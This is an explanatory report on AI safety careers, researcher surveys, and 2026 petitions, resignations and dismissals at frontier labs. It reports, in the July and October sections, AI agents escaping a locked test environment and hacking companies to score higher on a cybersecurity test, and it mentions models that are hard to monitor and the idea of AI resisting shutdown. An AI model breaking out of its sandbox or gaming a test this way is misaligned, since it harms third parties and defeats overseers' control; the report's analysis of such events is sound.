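Whether the programme does net good depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does compared with the good one safety researcher does. Producing eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher is a large net gain if the harm and good are equal, but a net loss if one capabilities researcher does as much harm as ten safety researchers do good. The organiser thinks a programme would break even with about one new safety researcher for every 100 in capabilities, though one for every ten is also plausible. Critics could reasonably think it takes more than eight safety researchers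 to offset one capabilities researcher. No data settle the question, and averages may mislead, because a single alumnus who found a much cheaper way to train models or solved a major safety problem could outweigh everyone else. The head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says the organisation almost certainly would not exist without MATS.

Critics also dispute whether the eight are doing safety work. Some argue that much alignment research makes today's models more reliable, and therefore more profitable, without helping to control much more capable ones. On that view, many people counted as working on safety are helping to advance capabilities, as critics of early work on RLHF have long said.

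The figures make it unlikely that safety fellowships mainly train capabilities researchers. Even a tenth of alumni taking capabilities jobs would add little to the labs' workforce, and the labs could have hired other people for some of those jobs. If the fellowships speed up AI much, they probably do so through the work of safety staff inside labs, which surveys of job titles cannot measure.

### Mechanize

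Critics of the safety field also cite Mechanize, a startup that Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded in 2025 after leaving Epoch AI. Open Philanthropy provided much of Epoch AI's funding, hoping that measuring and forecasting AI progress would help society prepare. Mechanize announced that its eventual aim was to automate all work. It does capabilities work, building simulated tasks, such as software projects, that AI companies can use to train and test their models.

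Critics thought that donors who wanted to reduce the risks of AI had paid for the expertise and reputation behind a company that would speed up AI development. Supporters of Epoch AI could answer that it was never a training programme for safety researchers, and that policymakers as well as companies use its data.

Mechanize's founders seem to have chosen work that suited views they already held, rather than being worried about AI and then won over by money. Barnett had argued publicly against a long pause in AI development in 2023, well before he left, although the founders' views may have changed earlier in ways that nobody recorded. This makes Mechanize weak evidence that safety training turns people towards capabilities work. But years spent measuring what AI systems can't yet do also prepare someone to help improve them, and Mechanize is good evidence that donors can't control how people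 later use what they learned.

### A close community with few funders

Sociologists call people an occupational community when they do the same work, take much of their identity from it and socialise with each other outside it. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe the AI safety field in similar terms in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from a related charity, win a fellowship, and then post the results on the same forum, where future employers read them.

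In the MATS survey, alumni most often published their research as posts on LessWrong, a web forum, and 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme. They valued their peers more than their mentors. One wrote that MATS had put them "much more 'in the alignment world'", and that being in the community made them more likely to aim big life decisions at AI safety.

Such a community can do some of what a profession does for its members. It gives people standards other than their employer's, and someone who quits a lab on principle will find colleagues who respect the decision and may help with the next job. This makes it easier to leave a lab or to object while working there.

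Hiring through recommendations from a small circle can also make people think alike, because a newcomer who thinks the circle's favourite research is mistaken may struggle to get recommended. Ahmed and colleagues were concerned that the AI safety community's moral convictions and its claims about AI had become hard to separate. One MATS alumnus came away feeling out of place in the field, though a single comment isn't enough to tell whether disagreement was the reason.

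Funding is also concentrated among a few donors. MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. The collapse of FTX showed how quickly a donor can disappear. Even a secure donor affects which questions people study, because researchers who need a grant will propose what they think the donor wants to fund.

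The labs also have influence because they supply many of the mentors and the best-paid jobs. A fellow who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to choose a topic that interests Anthropic and to be careful about criticising it. Staff at METR, who have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, have similar incentives because they could earn far more at either company. Nobody has measured whether this softens their findings. METR's high salaries should reduce the temptation, but they cost donors a great deal, and some of the field's newest donors hold their wealth in the labs' shares. The British government's institute does not depend on those donors, but it has to recruit with salaries about a third of METR's.

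## What AI researchers and engineers say in surveys and interviews

Counts of job moves and postings show where people work, but not what they think of the work. Surveys and interviews are a more direct way to find that out, but most respondents work at universities or ordinary software companies, and frontier lab staff are the hardest group to reach.

### What worries AI researchers

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers to take a survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 of the replies, which come from 4.3% of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to do so.

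Of those who answered, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23%, fewer than 1,000 people, included government staff as well as company researchers. The team invited only people who had posted papers to a public archive between January 2020 and February 2024. This probably excluded many capabilities staff at frontier labs, who publish little.

The survey's respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and that extreme threats get too much attention in public debate.

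The 3.4% figure depends on how the team drew its categories. Another 4.0% worried about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, 1.6% about unspecified dangers, and 1.0% about people losing control over their lives. One answer in the unspecified group said that human-level AI is coming and "we are not ready in terms of safety". If no answer fell into two of these categories, the four together make up 10%, about the same share as malicious use.

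In an older survey, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. This is compatible with the UCL result, because a researcher can think extinction has a one in ten chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. But asking for a single worry hides how seriously researchers take their other worries. Both surveys predate Meta's recruiting campaign and the staff petitions of 2026, so they are better evidence of past opinion than of current opinion.

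The pay needed to recruit AI researchers depends partly on how many of them object to AI development at all. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and 9% thought the risks were greater. If qualified researchers hold similar views about frontier models, labs can fill their posts without paying extra to overcome moral objections. But O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Pay and an employer's reputation probably have the most influence on people like these, who could reasonably accept or refuse a capabilities job.

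Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Most also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. About half (51%) believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, was inevitable, and they were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Someone who believes AGI is inevitable has less reason to think that refusing a capabilities job would change anything.

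### How company researchers differ

Company researchers in the UCL survey gave much the same answers as university researchers. In companies, 43% thought AI firms should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work, compared with 47% in universities. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk was the main worry of about 3% in both groups. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely to worry about hype (7% against 4%), which one would not expect if working for a company simply made people more enthusiastic.

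These figures cover companies of every kind, from banks to chipmakers, so they are weak evidence about frontier labs. If lab staff made up 5% of the respondents from companies, their opinions could be very unusual without noticeably changing the group's average.

Field's survey of 111 experts has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, and asked how well they knew some basic ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem itself or knew only the name.

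Field reports that industry staff agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. Safety researchers averaged 1.57. But these averages are consistent with groups of only 14 industry staff and seven safety researchers. If two of those 14 had each answered two points lower, the gap between industry and academia would have almost disappeared.

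The respondents who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but it could equally be that people who are already worried read more about safety. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short warnings about technology or a short news article that did not mention such risks. The warnings barely changed their opinions. That counts somewhat against Field's explanation, though one passage is very little exposure compared with years in a job.

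For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four used to. The interviews were mainly about whether AI could take over AI research and so speed up its own development. Twenty of the 25 considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

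All the current lab researchers had thought about this possibility and said colleagues discussed it regularly. One said the company's leaders raised such worries themselves. Academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student said that anyone who brought it up at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Joining a lab does not seem to stop people from thinking about the dangers, but a company can encourage discussion without letting it delay a product.

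The interviewees' explanations for the divide include both sorting and adaptation. Some lab staff said that "deep believers" in powerful AI tend to leave universities for the labs. A former lab researcher said instead that people inside had seen how fast AI was improving and had watched the sceptics' arguments fail. Others pointed out that labs have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do, because they depend on investors. All three explanations could be true, but 25 interviews with a non-random sample cannot show how much each contributes.

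### What engineers do about their concerns

Doubts about one's work are common in the wider software industry. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company (reported in IT Brew, 2026). Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied what happens after software engineers develop such concerns. They surveyed 115 engineers in summer 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. The engineers volunteered because they had a concern to report, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time.

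Whether engineers could get a concern addressed depended largely on how much of the business they were questioning. When one engineer found a possible error in safety software for construction cranes, the company investigated promptly because it wanted the software to work. The same engineer objected to a feature that would round off map coordinates and could wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client dismissed the objection, the manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and thought the whole business was wrong. "It's not really a concern you can raise," the engineer said, because raising it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

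A safety researcher who finds a flaw in a model is in a similar position to the engineer who reported the crane error, at least if the flaw costs little to fix. Someone at a frontier lab who thinks nobody should be building more capable models is more like the payday lender's employee. Labs could therefore respond well to many small safety complaints while their staff have no effective way to raise the largest one.

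Some engineers deliberately worked slowly or badly, and others asked for a different project, which was easier for senior staff at companies with many projects. A few issued ultimatums. One refused to install a rushed update to hospital software and told a manager to fire them if necessary, and the managers reconsidered. Resigning or turning down work had mixed results. One engineer who turned down a contract saw the company hire someone else, and wished they had taken the job and done it badly. Another, the only competent programmer on a project, thought that leaving had probably ended it. Both outcomes fit the economic argument that refusal achieves most when the person is hard to replace.

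Money was one of the main obstacles to acting on concerns about their work. Engineers mentioned dependants, high prices and, in one case, "the big bag of money" that came with a job they had doubts about. Those who did act often had savings, few debts or parents who could help, and one had inherited life insurance money. Immigration status also mattered. One interviewee said Indian engineers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs often have to take whatever work is available. Others feared bad references. After one engineer raised a concern in the aid sector, a director told them their career there was more or less over.

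Frontier lab researchers are much richer than most of the engineers in the study, so fewer of them depend on their next pay cheque, but they can have far more to lose in unvested shares. The study's findings on money therefore apply best to junior staff and to people whose wealth is in shares they can't yet sell. Programmers could find work easily at the time of the study, and one interviewee thought this gave them a special duty to object, but young developers now have fewer alternatives.

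Widder and colleagues also found that a friendly workplace could make it harder to object. Some engineers kept quiet because they liked their boss, while one found it easier to challenge a manager after working remotely and feeling less attached. Close colleagues and a shared mission help labs keep their staff and might discourage objections in the same way, though nobody in this study worked at a lab.

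### When objecting is part of the job

Some companies pay people to raise concerns, but doing so can still put their careers at risk. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample probably leaves out some of the people under the most pressure.

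Ethics workers said that product teams were usually friendly but had a launch date to meet. Most had no authority to require changes, so they had to persuade people. One worker almost never used the words "ethics" or "fairness" with engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships this persuasion depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

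Companies judged staff on measures such as revenue and user numbers, and preventing a harm rarely improved either. A worker who delayed a launch could therefore damage a colleague's chances of promotion as well as their own. One man who had started his company's ethics programme left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. Interviewees thought the risks were greater for people from marginalised groups, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

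These incentives can change people's behaviour without changing their values. An engineer may care about harm as much as when they were hired and still learn not to mention it before a launch. A survey of opinions would not detect that change, so researchers studying safety culture also have to ask what people did about their concerns.

A few interviewees described a better system, in which every project had to go through an early assessment and a committee reviewed the sensitive ones. Individuals then did not have to decide whether to make trouble. In 2022, Ali and colleagues studied teams that worked mainly on bias and fairness. Safety staff at frontier labs may have more status and better pay, but the number who left OpenAI in 2024 suggests that these do not always solve the problem.

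### Why lab researchers say they build AI

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, has been interviewing frontier lab researchers for about an hour each about AI and its effects. In June 2026 she told 80,000 Hours that most of them expected AI to destroy many jobs within a few years. She said it was also not unusual for lab researchers to think there was something like a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone.

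The most common reason they gave for building AI anyway was the hope that it would cure diseases and make people rich enough not to need jobs. Many also believed that somebody would build it whatever they did, so they might as well try to make it safer. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic gave a similar account, describing its staff as "locked in a race to get there first".

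Sun has met many young people who sought lab jobs because they feared falling into what they half-jokingly called a "permanent underclass" of people without shares in AI companies. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said about half her cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI labs.

If Sun is right, some people value lab shares as a kind of insurance. Suppose a researcher expects AI either to disappoint, in which case they can always find well-paid work, or to succeed so completely that their skills become worthless. Lab shares would be worth most in the second case, when the researcher would most need the money, so at the same price they would appeal more to this researcher than to someone who expects AI to change little. Fear of what AI will do to jobs could therefore draw people into capabilities work. The opposite happened in the Zurich experiments, where the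 people most troubled by the work stayed away.

Sun's interviews are off the record, so nobody else can check them, and some were with friends and acquaintances. People may also prefer to give a noble reason, or in some circles a cynical one. But her account includes motives that the surveys did not ask about, and a larger study could test them.

More than 1,200 AI workers signed a petition in July 2026 asking Washington to help plan a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The petition does not show what workers who didn't sign think, but an anonymous survey could include them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has opened one to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI, asking how companies handle risks and concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare the companies,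 so the report will not show whether the more worried researchers have gathered at Anthropic.

### A study that could separate sorting from adaptation

A one-time survey cannot show whether people chose a job because of their views or formed those views on the job. A better study would start with people who had not yet decided where to work, such as doctoral students two years from finishing. Researchers would ask them how dangerous they thought AI was, whether they would delay a profitable release over a safety concern, and how much extra pay would persuade them to switch between safety and capabilities work. The researchers would repeat these questions with the same people every year, wherever they went.

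Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 AI researchers and engineers join frontier labs and 100 take other jobs. Before anyone starts work, 60 of the future lab staff and 50 of the others are calm about AI risk. Two years later, 75 of the lab staff and 55 of the others are calm. A survey at that point would find a gap of 20 percentage points. Ten of those points existed before anyone started work, so they are due to sorting. Over the two years, the share who were calm rose by five points outside the labs, perhaps because of reassuring news, and by 15 points inside them. The extra ten-point rise among lab staff is the best estimate of adaptation.

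The study would have to keep following people who left. If 15 of the 25 worried lab researchers resigned, 75 of the remaining 85, or 88%, would be calm. A study of current staff alone would then greatly overstate how much the job had changed people's minds.

The two groups' views might have diverged even without the jobs, since people who want to join a lab may already be moving toward its views. Comparing recruits with applicants the lab narrowly rejected would reduce this problem. To look for an effect of money, researchers could compare people who joined the same lab shortly before and shortly after a jump in its share price. Their jobs would be nearly identical, but the earlier recruits would have much more to lose by leaving. If the earlier recruits also became calmer, that would be fairly good evidence that the shares had influenced their views.

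Recruiting enough people for the study would be difficult. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% in a single comparison takes nearly 400 people in each group. At the UCL survey's completion rate, that would mean inviting more than 7,000 people per group, and perhaps only a few thousand in the world can train frontier models. Questioning the same people repeatedly lowers the number needed, but the study would still need a high response rate. Universities and fellowships such as MATS could help by enrolling people early. The labs could also help, as long as an outside body kept the answers, because staff with unvested shares might not tell their employer what they think.

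Even clear evidence of adaptation would not show whether the job had distorted people's judgement or taught them something. The study could test this by also collecting predictions that can be checked later, such as whether a new model will break out of a test environment within a year. If lab staff became calmer and their predictions became more accurate than outsiders', they had probably learned from the work, but if their predictions got worse as they became calmer, there would be good reason to distrust their reassurance.

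## Petitions, resignations and dismissals at AI companies in 2026

Surveys and interviews mostly record what AI researchers think when they can say it without consequences. In 2026 many lab employees voiced concerns under their own names, and several resigned or lost their jobs. These cases give some evidence of how much influence staff have over a frontier lab, although most of that evidence comes from journalists or from people defending one side.

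### From military use to the pace of AI

In February, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter on the military use of AI. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US military at the time, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. These objections concerned how customers might use AI. By summer, staff were also questioning how fast their companies were building it.

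On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the software company Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of several labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research.

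The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, so people could sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was necessary. Their published comments show that they disagreed about this. One Anthropic engineer did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. An OpenAI researcher who trains the company's base models was afraid of every future without a negotiated slowdown soon.

Some critics thought the wording was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped agents or the end of humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the ambiguity was deliberate and that a blunter statement would have attracted fewer and less prominent signatories.

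### Who signed

A copy of the list made on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Andrew Trask compared a slightly later count with the number of LinkedIn users who listed each company as their employer, and Mowshowitz reproduces the results.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
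|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is the least reliable, because the headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. At every company, researchers were probably more likely to sign than staff overall. For example, if 40% of Anthropic's employees did technical work and 90% of its signatories did, about 22% of its technical staff would have signed. The list isn't detailed enough to confirm this, because many signatories gave no job title, and those who did include a recruiter and an account executive.

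The total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The response was still small compared with the one to OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023, which nearly every employee signed. Unlike that letter, the 2026 statement contained no threat to quit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and both companies endorsed the statement, so a signature does not necessarily indicate dissent. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, so the statement cannot have caused that position.

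Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) withheld their names, even though signing a document that the chief executive has signed should carry little risk. Some may have feared their employer, while others may have wanted to avoid online abuse or protect their chances of getting a later job.

### The September resignations

Jacob Coxon, who was on the July list, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was a capabilities researcher who had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had grasped this but believed they must win the race because nobody else would be as careful (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that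 AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he thought a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also thought fear of OpenAI and China sometimes became excessive and helped people justify pressing on.

Coxon gave up all his equity in Anthropic but still held shares in OpenAI. These left him with some interest in the industry's success, though he was criticising OpenAI as well. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether, which makes his the clearest case in 2026 of someone giving up capabilities work over its dangers.

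Two senior safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, people don't have to be calm about AI to be promoted at Anthropic, though this is one manager's impression and he gave no figures.

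Within days, two safety researchers left frontier labs for METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton left Anthropic, where he had led the team working on how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Yicai (2026, in Chinese) reports that Engels turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the chance of losing control of AI above 20% and had become convinced that "we" were not in control of the situation.

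None of the accounts reports how much pay either man turned down. METR's salaries are competitive with the labs', but it offers no shares, so the loss was probably in equity. Both men moved from one safety job to another, so the number of safety researchers did not change. Benton moved outside the labs because he was concerned about secrecy. He pointed out that the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face only because the agents had reached the open internet, and he feared that a company could lose control of a system without anyone outside knowing.

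METR is well placed to reduce that secrecy because several labs let it examine their strongest internal models. But it depends on the labs for access and on their employees for information, and the next dispute was about this dependence.

### October at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were safety researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team who had signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to the three, she also coined this use of "pacing".

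They gave their side a week later in a four-page letter and in separate posts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but never gave details or put the reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

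The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information, which had reported on 1 September that the model might be hard to monitor.

OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. In a memo OpenAI gave to NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with METR and keeping models easy to monitor.

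The public evidence does not establish who is right. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), but so had many colleagues who kept their jobs. Hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, publicly asked whether things were moving too fast, as Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes, so OpenAI evidently tolerates some public doubt. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks, whatever their views, and may have good legal reasons not to publish the details.

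Still, the vagueness can do damage. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three disclosed, so a cautious employee can't tell which conversation broke the rules and will avoid talking to outside evaluators at all. The dismissed staff wrote that former colleagues were already afraid to speak. To protect both confidential information and honest staff, an independent reviewer could examine the evidence and publish a short finding on whether the rules were clear and whether OpenAI applied them equally to everyone.

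David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the same time, but no report has linked his departure to the dismissals. He had led transparency work on the safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)).

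Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants. OpenAI answered that it kept strengthening its safety practices. Some chatbot faults do appear only when many people use the product, but that is a poor defence of the method for an agent that breaks into other companies during a test.

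Robinson wrote in an essay, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He had probably vested many of his shares, so he could afford to leave more easily than Coxon. He was also one of the few employees who remembered the company's earlier launches.

### Whether scarce researchers can change company policy

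Curi argues that the shortage of top researchers gives them enormous leverage over their employers. After some of these researchers criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

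OpenAI accepts that its staff debate these matters but says its positions ultimately come from "what we're seeing in our own technology". Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash, and that they expected some kind of regulation and wanted to influence its terms.

The timing fits all three explanations, because within a few weeks the attack on Hugging Face alarmed researchers, gave executives new evidence about their own models and made politicians more hostile. Everyone giving an account also has a reason to slant it, since employees like to think they were effective and a company does not want to look as if its staff run it. A case in which staff got something they wanted against the company's commercial and political interests would be stronger evidence of their influence.

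Cancelling the donation was a small concession for the company, because the money was to come from Brockman and the group had become an embarrassment. Supporting a state bill is a larger concession, but still a small one if some regulation is coming anyway.

OpenAI and Anthropic both took the far more expensive step of pausing model training in 2026 while they investigated their agents' behaviour. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to growing concern, including the July statement. But by the end of July Altman had said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause, which suggests that the attack mattered more than the signatures. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

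New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an article in October. They had left in different years and for different reasons, including the risk of losing control of AI, military contracts, and a belief that they could study unemployment better from outside. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language summary, most had known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they lost trust in the companies' leaders. Employees described managers who listened carefully and promised changes but did not make them.

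These interviews are evidence against the idea that researchers have great influence, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. People who persuade their managers have less reason to resign, so a group of former employees will contain more people who failed to persuade them than people who succeeded. The interviews also provide some evidence about adaptation, since the eight former employees did not become calmer about AI through their jobs. However, anyone whose job did reassure them would probably still be there.

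Staff probably have some influence over what their companies say to politicians, and over decisions that require little sacrifice from the company. The evidence that they can slow the development of new models is much weaker, which fits what Widder and colleagues found among ordinary software engineers.

### Why the signatories do not slow their own companies

An obvious objection to "Pacing the Frontier" is that some of its signatories run the companies that are racing. Amodei, for example, could slow Anthropic down without the US government's help.

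The usual reply is that a company that slowed down alone would achieve little, because others would take the lead. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two labs can each race or slow down, and each scores the outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each scores 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each lab scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed down.

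If an agreement included inspections and a lab caught racing alone lost two points as a penalty, that lab would score 2 instead of 4, and neither lab would gain by breaking the agreement. The signatories were asking the government to make roughly this kind of agreement possible.

However, those scores assume a lab would like to race alone. Someone who thinks racing has a 10% chance of killing everybody, including the winner, might score racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. Each lab would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Inspections would still help, mainly by reassuring each side. If lab leaders believe what they say about the danger, they may be closer to this situation than to a true prisoner's dilemma, and agreement should be easier than they suggest.

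The reply is also a stronger objection to stopping altogether than to smaller steps. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival could spend two months on safety and still be ahead. It could also move researchers from capabilities to safety work. Mowshowitz thinks this would benefit the labs themselves, since all of them invest too little in controlling their own models. A signatory who manages a large team could start moving researchers immediately, without a treaty.

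Junior signatories cannot decide how fast their company moves, and a single engineer who refuses to work on the next model will barely delay it.

### A pledge to stop work together

A May 2026 proposal on the web forum LessWrong was meant for people in that position. Researchers would sign a pledge to stop work only if enough others did the same.

Suppose 2,000 people can do frontier capabilities work and the pledge takes effect at 1,000 signatures. The first 999 signatories carry on as usual. When one more person signs, all 1,000 stop on an agreed date. The main reason not to resign alone is that one person would give up a salary and shares without changing anything, and the pledge avoids this. It also takes advantage of how scarce these researchers are, because a company can replace one of them but not half of its best people at once.

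The first difficulty is whether to publish the list of signatories. If it is public, employers can see whom to dismiss or win over before it reaches the threshold. If it is secret, someone trustworthy has to keep it and check that each signatory does capabilities work. Salespeople and recruiters signed the July statement, and their absence would not delay a training run.

The threshold would also have to apply to each company separately. Anthropic employed 47% of the first-day signatories in July. A pledge with a similar mix of signatories could cripple the lab whose staff worry most about safety and leave its competitors largely unaffected. Labs in China might not be affected at all.

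Even if enough people signed, they might not keep their promise to strike. Each signatory would have to choose again on the day, and anyone who stayed at work would keep their unvested shares and become more valuable while colleagues were away. Strikers on work visas could have to leave the country. Because signing has no immediate consequences, some people would sign without thinking hard about whether they would strike. The organisers would also need to settle the conditions for returning to work in advance, or the strike could collapse in arguments about its aims.

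A pledge could still be useful despite these problems. If it reached even a third of its target, executives would learn how many people were close to walking out, and signatories would learn that they were not alone. But "Pacing the Frontier" attracted about 4% of staff at its signatories' three main employers even though it committed nobody to anything, so a promise to stop work would probably attract far fewer.

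### Bargaining power when AI does the research

Threatening to stop work gives employees less leverage if they are easy to replace, and AI systems are taking over more of their work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the July list that models do more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, a colleague, said he had written his own code a year earlier but no longer wrote any. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

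Automation need not weaken every researcher's bargaining power equally. In a hypothetical lab of 100 researchers, AI takes over four fifths of the work and 20 people can manage the rest. Before automation, a walkout by 50 people would have halved the lab's output. Afterwards, the lab could lose 80 people and continue, provided it kept the right 20. Those 20 would gain power, because each would be responsible for five times as much of the lab's output.

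Bargaining power would therefore first become concentrated in a few senior people, and would disappear only when AI could do their work too. The effect on safety until then would depend on who those people are. Marks's remark about seniority suggests they may be more worried than most, but they are also likely to own the most shares. Since Joseph's list already includes designing experiments, they could soon stop being indispensable.

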